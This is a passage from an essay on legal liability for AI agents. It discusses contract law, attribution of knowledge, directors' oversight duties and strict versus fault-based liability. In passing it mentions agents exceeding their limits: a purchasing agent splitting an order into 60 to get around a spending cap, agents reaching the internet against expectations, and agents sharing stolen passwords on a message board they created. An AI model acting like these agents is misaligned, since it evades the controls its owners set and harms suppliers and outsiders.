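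Article 8 of the Model Law contains an exception, which countries may leave out. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The Model Law leaves open who has to prove these two conditions.

| What the purchasing agent does | Could the manufacturer reasonably have expected it? | Should the supplier have known it was unexpected? | Can the supplier rely on it? |
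|---|---|---|---|
| Splits a large purchase into 60 orders | Yes, since the software limited only single orders | Probably not | Yes |
| Offers by email to pay 100 times the list price | No | Yes | No |
| Orders the wrong grade of steel after misreading a data sheet | Arguably | No | Yes |

Article 8 is optional because the drafters mostly thought existing law could deal with surprises, but the existing law of mistake would not help the manufacturer much. In *Quoine*, the Singapore Court of Appeal explained that one party's mistake makes a contract void at common law only if it concerns a term, such as the price, and the other party knows about it. A wrong belief about the surrounding circumstances does not count. The court cited an English case from 1871, in which a racehorse trainer who bought new oats believing they were old could not escape the bargain merely because the seller knew what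 he believed. Similarly, the manufacturer's belief that its monthly total was still under £250,000 concerned the circumstances of the 52nd order, not one of its terms.

The simplest remedy is to tell the supplier about the limit in advance. The manufacturer could write into its supply contracts that orders above £250,000 in a calendar month need confirmation from a named person. The supplier would then have a reason to track the total, and it couldn't easily claim to have been misled about the agent's authority. Standard wording may eventually be available. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of terms for businesses that contract through automated systems, written for the European Law Institute. The Institute had not yet approved the May 2026 version.

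### Air Canada's chatbot

An agent can also create liability by giving wrong information. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares. It suggested that Moffatt could book a flight and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused a refund.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and won in February 2024. The airline had argued that it was not liable for what its agents, servants or representatives said, including the chatbot. The tribunal said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission", according to the Canadian law firm Lerners. Moffatt had claimed $880. *Airline ordered to compensate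 a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance on it and a resulting loss. People often cite the case as if it made companies responsible for whatever their AI does, but an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly and corrected it promptly might have had a defence.

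The case is also weak authority. Hedley (2024), in a note to fellow legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially, though he expected many similar cases. Its reasoning could still help the steel supplier. If the purchasing agent emailed that the factory would need 60 loads a month all year, and the supplier bought stock because of this, the supplier might recover its loss even if the email was too vague to be a contract.

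### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Many legal duties apply to a company only if it knows a particular fact, such as that it has acquired a large stake in another firm. A company has no mind, so a court must decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. The best-known decision on this is the Privy Council's *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia Ltd v Securities Commission* (1995), an appeal from New Zealand in which the board also knew nothing.

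Meridian was a Hong Kong investment company. In 1990 its chief investment officer, Koo, and a senior portfolio manager, Ng, joined a plan to take over a cash-rich New Zealand company and use its assets for themselves. They had authority to trade Asian shares, and misused it to pay for a 49 per cent holding with money Meridian managed. New Zealand law required anyone who knew they held such a stake to give notice of it. Koo and Ng knew about the holding, but Meridian's managing director and board did not, and the company gave no notice.

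Courts had traditionally looked for the person who was a company's "directing mind and will". A lecture published by Lincoln's Inn (2018) traces the phrase to an English case about a ship that ran aground after its badly maintained engines failed. New Zealand's Court of Appeal took this approach and found that Koo was Meridian's directing mind.

The Privy Council agreed that Meridian had broken the law but did not think Koo's rank decided the matter. A court should first apply the company's constitution, company law and the ordinary rules of agency. If those rules would defeat the purpose of a particular law, the court must decide whose knowledge that law was meant to cover. The law Meridian broke was meant to make large shareholders reveal themselves quickly, so the relevant knowledge was that of whoever bought the shares with the company's authority. Lord Hoffmann, who gave the judgment,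 said a narrower rule would have rewarded boards for paying as little attention as possible to their investment managers.

He did not mean that everything an employee knows or does counts against the company. If a company lets an employee drive a lorry and the employee kills somebody by driving recklessly, the company isn't automatically guilty of manslaughter. A court has to decide for each law whether what the employee knew or did counts against the company.

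This makes it hard to say in general whether OpenAI "knew" in May 2026 that its agents were reaching the internet. One of its teams had seen them do it, which might be enough under a rule like the one in *Meridian*, but not under a rule concerned with what directors or senior executives knew, unless somebody had told them. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with the accounts clerk who adds up the steel orders.

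### When no human knew

An AI agent could manage the portfolio in Koo's place. If it bought shares in the same company through several funds, the total could pass the level at which the law requires notice without anyone looking at it. The *Meridian* rule attributes to the company the knowledge of whoever acquired the shares with its authority. Here the software acquired them, so a court applying the rule would face the question of whether software can know anything, which most judges would rather not decide.

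A court could count the data in the agent's records as the company's knowledge. This would serve the purpose of a disclosure law well, but it would also treat the company as knowing everything in its files, including 50 petabytes of logs that nobody has read. The court could instead ask what the agent's owner would have known after reasonable checks, which is fairer but turns a rule about knowledge into a rule about care. If the court held that the company knew nothing, it would again reward inattention, which Lord Hoffmann wanted to avoid.

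Singapore's courts have dealt with part of this problem in a dispute between B2C2 and Quoine. B2C2 used a program to trade cryptocurrencies on Quoine's exchange. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's systems left the exchange with almost no orders, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. It argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 must have known about it, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when the programs made them.

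The Singapore Court of Appeal looked at the programmer's state of mind. Both sides used deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input, so the output could be traced to the programmer's choices. The court asked whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that only a party making a mistake would accept such an offer, and had meant to take advantage of it. The programmer had not, so the contracts stood. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges held Quoine liable for reversing the trades. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the prices would at once have recognised a serious error.

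The majority's test is difficult to apply to the purchasing agent, which can respond differently to the same web page on different days. The agent also has no single programmer. The model's developer has never heard of the manufacturer, the vendor built a product for hundreds of customers, and a technician wrote the instructions from notes by R. Hughes, the agent's owner. None of them chose to split the steel order. Hughes's state of mind is probably the most relevant, because Hughes decided what the agent was for, but it shows only that Hughes wanted to buy steel.

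Another part of the ruling fits AI agents better. Knowledge gained after the program was written also counts if a person running it learns of the problem before the contract forms and lets the program continue in order to profit from the problem. The same reasoning could apply to an organisation whose staff see an agent misbehaving and leave it running. Escalation rules would then have legal as well as practical consequences, because they determine who learns of a problem in time to stop it.

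UNCITRAL's drafters considered a general rule on state of mind. One suggestion was to infer state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use. According to UNCITRAL, they left the matter to judges because countries' laws and the possible situations vary too much.

Legislators can also avoid the problem by requiring controls instead of making liability depend on what someone knew. The SEC's case against Knight Capital rested on a rule that required brokers with direct market access to have adequate risk controls. Knight's were inadequate, and the SEC did not have to show that anyone knew the old function was still on a server. The American statute behind the four control objectives works in a similar way. This is probably the more promising model for AI agents, because investigators can examine controls even when no person was involved in what the agent did.

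### The defence that the AI acted by itself

In California, a company sued over harm allegedly caused by its AI agent may not argue that the agent caused the harm autonomously. *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars this argument for any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records that the bill, AB 316, passed its last Assembly vote 78 to 0 and became law on 13 October 2025. The law firm Baker Botts says it took effect on 1 January 2026 and describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

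The rule is narrow because it removes one defence without creating any new liability. The person suing still has to show, for example, that the company was negligent and that its negligence caused the harm. The company may still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

The law bars a company from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but lets it argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to do what this one did. A defence lawyer may be able to tell much the same story with either argument. The second argument weakens with every published incident. Before the summer of 2026, a company might have persuaded a jury that nobody could expect agents to set up a message board and share stolen passwords on it. A company whose agents did this in 2027 would have to explain why it had not heard about the incident with OpenAI's agents.

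Article 10 of the Model Law applies the same idea more broadly, so that a party can't escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system. Evans and colleagues similarly expect organisations in Australia to be generally liable for what their AI systems do, even without explicit human instruction. This is a law firm's general advice to boards, and they cite no case in which a court applied it to an AI agent.

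### Directors and officers in Delaware

Directors are not automatically liable when their company is. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have largely shaped the American law on when directors answer for something they did not know about. The leading case is *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements after employees made illegal payments to doctors, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent it.

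The Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that shows them whether the company is obeying the law. It approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, and remarked that this kind of claim was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win. Under later rulings, a shareholder has to show either that the directors made no real attempt to create such a system or that they had one and consciously ignored the information it provided.

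*Marchand v Barnhill* (2019) is one of the few such claims to survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the complaint, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received alarming test results that never appeared in the board's minutes. Blue Bell complied with ordinary food regulations, but the Delaware Supreme Court did not accept this as a substitute for board oversight, because food safety was "mission critical" to a company that sold only ice cream.

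Kaplan and Gavril (2022), in *Board Consideration of AI and Other Autonomous Computer Systems*, see a trend towards more active boards. They mention a case in which the Court of Chancery criticized the board of an aircraft manufacturer, evidently Boeing, for not monitoring the safety of an automated flight control system. If an AI system is critical to the business, they advise the company to build controls over it that have a clear path to the board.

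Such claims still rarely succeed, for several reasons:

- Carelessness is not enough. The shareholder has to show bad faith, and most Delaware companies have also used their right to shield directors from paying damages for mere negligence.
- The claim belongs to the company. A shareholder usually has to ask the board to sue first, or show why the directors could not judge the request fairly.
- The shareholder needs specific facts before being allowed to question witnesses. Often these come only from board minutes and similar documents.

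If the manufacturer were a Delaware company, a lawsuit against its directors over £44,100 of steel would almost certainly fail. An AI laboratory's directors are in a different position, because controlling its agents is arguably as central to its business as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell's. But a laboratory with a safety committee that meets and asks questions has a reporting system, so a shareholder would have to prove that the directors received warnings and deliberately did nothing. That is nearly impossible if nobody passed the warnings on.

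*McDonald's* (2023) partly closes this gap. Shareholders accused the company's former head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The Court of Chancery held that officers, the executives who run a company, also have a duty of oversight, normally limited to their own area. They have to collect information and report serious warnings upwards. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded when they learned of the problem.

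At a Delaware company, a finance director who kept a clerk's warning from the board could be more exposed to liability than the board members who never received it. The shareholder would still have to show bad faith, so an executive who honestly thought the matter was trivial would probably be safe.

### Britain and Australia

The UK applies a stricter system, the Senior Managers Regime, to banks and most other financial firms. Under the regime, which began in 2016, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, much like the owner field in a register of AI agents but with legal force. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area if they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that post. The regulator has to prove the manager's failure, but not bad faith.

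Regulators have already used the regime to penalise a manager who relied too heavily on a technology supplier. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that the supplier was ready to run the platform. A bank manager responsible for an AI agent bought from a vendor could easily be in the same position.

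The manufacturer is not a financial firm, so this regime does not apply to it. If it is a British company, its directors owe a general duty of reasonable care, skill and diligence under the Companies Act 2006. The courts can also ban people from serving as directors, and did so after Barings collapsed. In that case, the High Court held that directors may delegate work but must supervise it, and that they have a continuing duty to know enough about the business to do so. Leeson's superiors had not understood how he could be making such profits. A board that delegates purchasing to an agent none of its members could describe would be vulnerable to the same criticism.

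Australian directors must act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. Evans and colleagues write that this duty applies "squarely" to the governance of AI, including agents. The securities regulator can enforce the duty in court, so a case does not depend on shareholders.

In 2011 the Federal Court of Australia found that the directors of Centro, a shopping-centre group, had breached their duty by approving accounts that classed well over A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management and the auditors had also missed the error, but the court held that the directors knew enough about the debts to notice it if they had read the accounts carefully. The court would presumably take a similar view of directors who approved a report on AI agents that contradicted what they already knew.

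| | Delaware | UK financial firms | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed | Directors and officers | Senior managers with assigned areas | Directors and officers |
| What somebody has to prove | Bad faith, such as making no attempt at oversight or ignoring known warnings | The firm broke a rule and the manager did not take reasonable steps | Less care than a reasonable person would have used |
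| Who usually brings the case | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | A financial regulator | The securities regulator |
| When not knowing helps | If the person had made an honest attempt to be informed | If reasonable steps would not have revealed the problem | If a reasonable person in the post would not have known |

Ignorance is a much better defence in Delaware than in the other two jurisdictions, so a director who is merely inattentive has less to fear from the courts there. Delaware's boards are not necessarily less careful as a result, since reputation, insurers and regulators matter too.

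### Strict responsibility or fault

The hardest dispute is about harm to outsiders that have no contract with the organisation, such as Hugging Face. Under strict responsibility, the organisation pays for the harm its agents cause however careful it was, while under fault-based liability it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

The best argument for strict responsibility is a comparison with employees. In American and English law, an employer generally pays for the wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them well. If a manufacturer employs a human buyer who negligently wrecks a supplier's database, the manufacturer pays. If the manufacturer uses an AI agent that does the same thing, and the supplier has to prove that the manufacturer was careless, the manufacturer has reduced its legal risk by replacing a person with software. There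 seems little reason for the supplier to bear the cost of that choice.

Strict responsibility also covers harm that no reasonable control would prevent. Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing £500,000 of damage to outsiders, which is an expected loss of £10,000 a year. A control that costs £3,000 a year would halve this. The manufacturer has good reason to install the control under either a fault rule or a strict one, provided that a court would notice if it were missing. Outsiders bear the remaining £5,000 under the fault rule, and the manufacturer bears it under the strict rule. If the agent earns the manufacturer only £4,000 a year after paying for the control, its expected damage exceeds its earnings, but the manufacturer has a financial reason to switch it off only under the strict rule.

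The supplier would need the agent's logs to prove that a control was missing, but the manufacturer holds them. If the logs are incomplete, the manufacturer may benefit under a fault rule from having kept poor records.

The best argument for a fault rule is that users have limited control over their agents. A small company that buys an agent can't inspect the model, retrain it or stop the vendor from updating it. Making the company pay for a hidden flaw doesn't fix the flaw, and could bankrupt a firm that took every reasonable precaution. The company can reclaim the money from the vendor only if the vendor's contract allows it. A fault rule also makes organisations explain themselves. To decide whether the manufacturer was careless, a court has to find out who set the limits, who read the alerts and who decided that the monthly cap was too expensive. Under strict responsibility, the manufacturer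 could pay without answering any of these questions.

The comparison with employees is not exact either. An employer is liable for an employee's act only if the employee did wrong, which courts usually decide by comparing the employee with a reasonable person. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach. A court could instead ask whether the same act would have been wrongful if a human had done it, and hold the organisation liable if so. This seems the fairest solution for organisations that use agents, because it treats software and staff alike and doesn't require anyone to have known what the agent was doing.

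The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI. It applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. A person harmed has to prove the defect but not the maker's carelessness. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so neither the steel supplier nor Hugging Face could use it. The European Commission also proposed making fault easier to prove in claims over AI, but abandoned that proposal in 2025.

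Strict responsibility makes much less sense for individuals. An organisation can insure itself, spread the cost over thousands of transactions and decide how many agents to run. Hughes can do none of these things, and nobody sensible would agree to own an agent on those terms. If an organisation pays regardless of fault but a director or manager pays only for failing to take reasonable steps, the outsider gets compensation and the people in charge still have a reason to check what the agents do. Delaware's requirement of bad faith is probably too lenient, because a director can avoid liability while learning very little about what the company's agents do.
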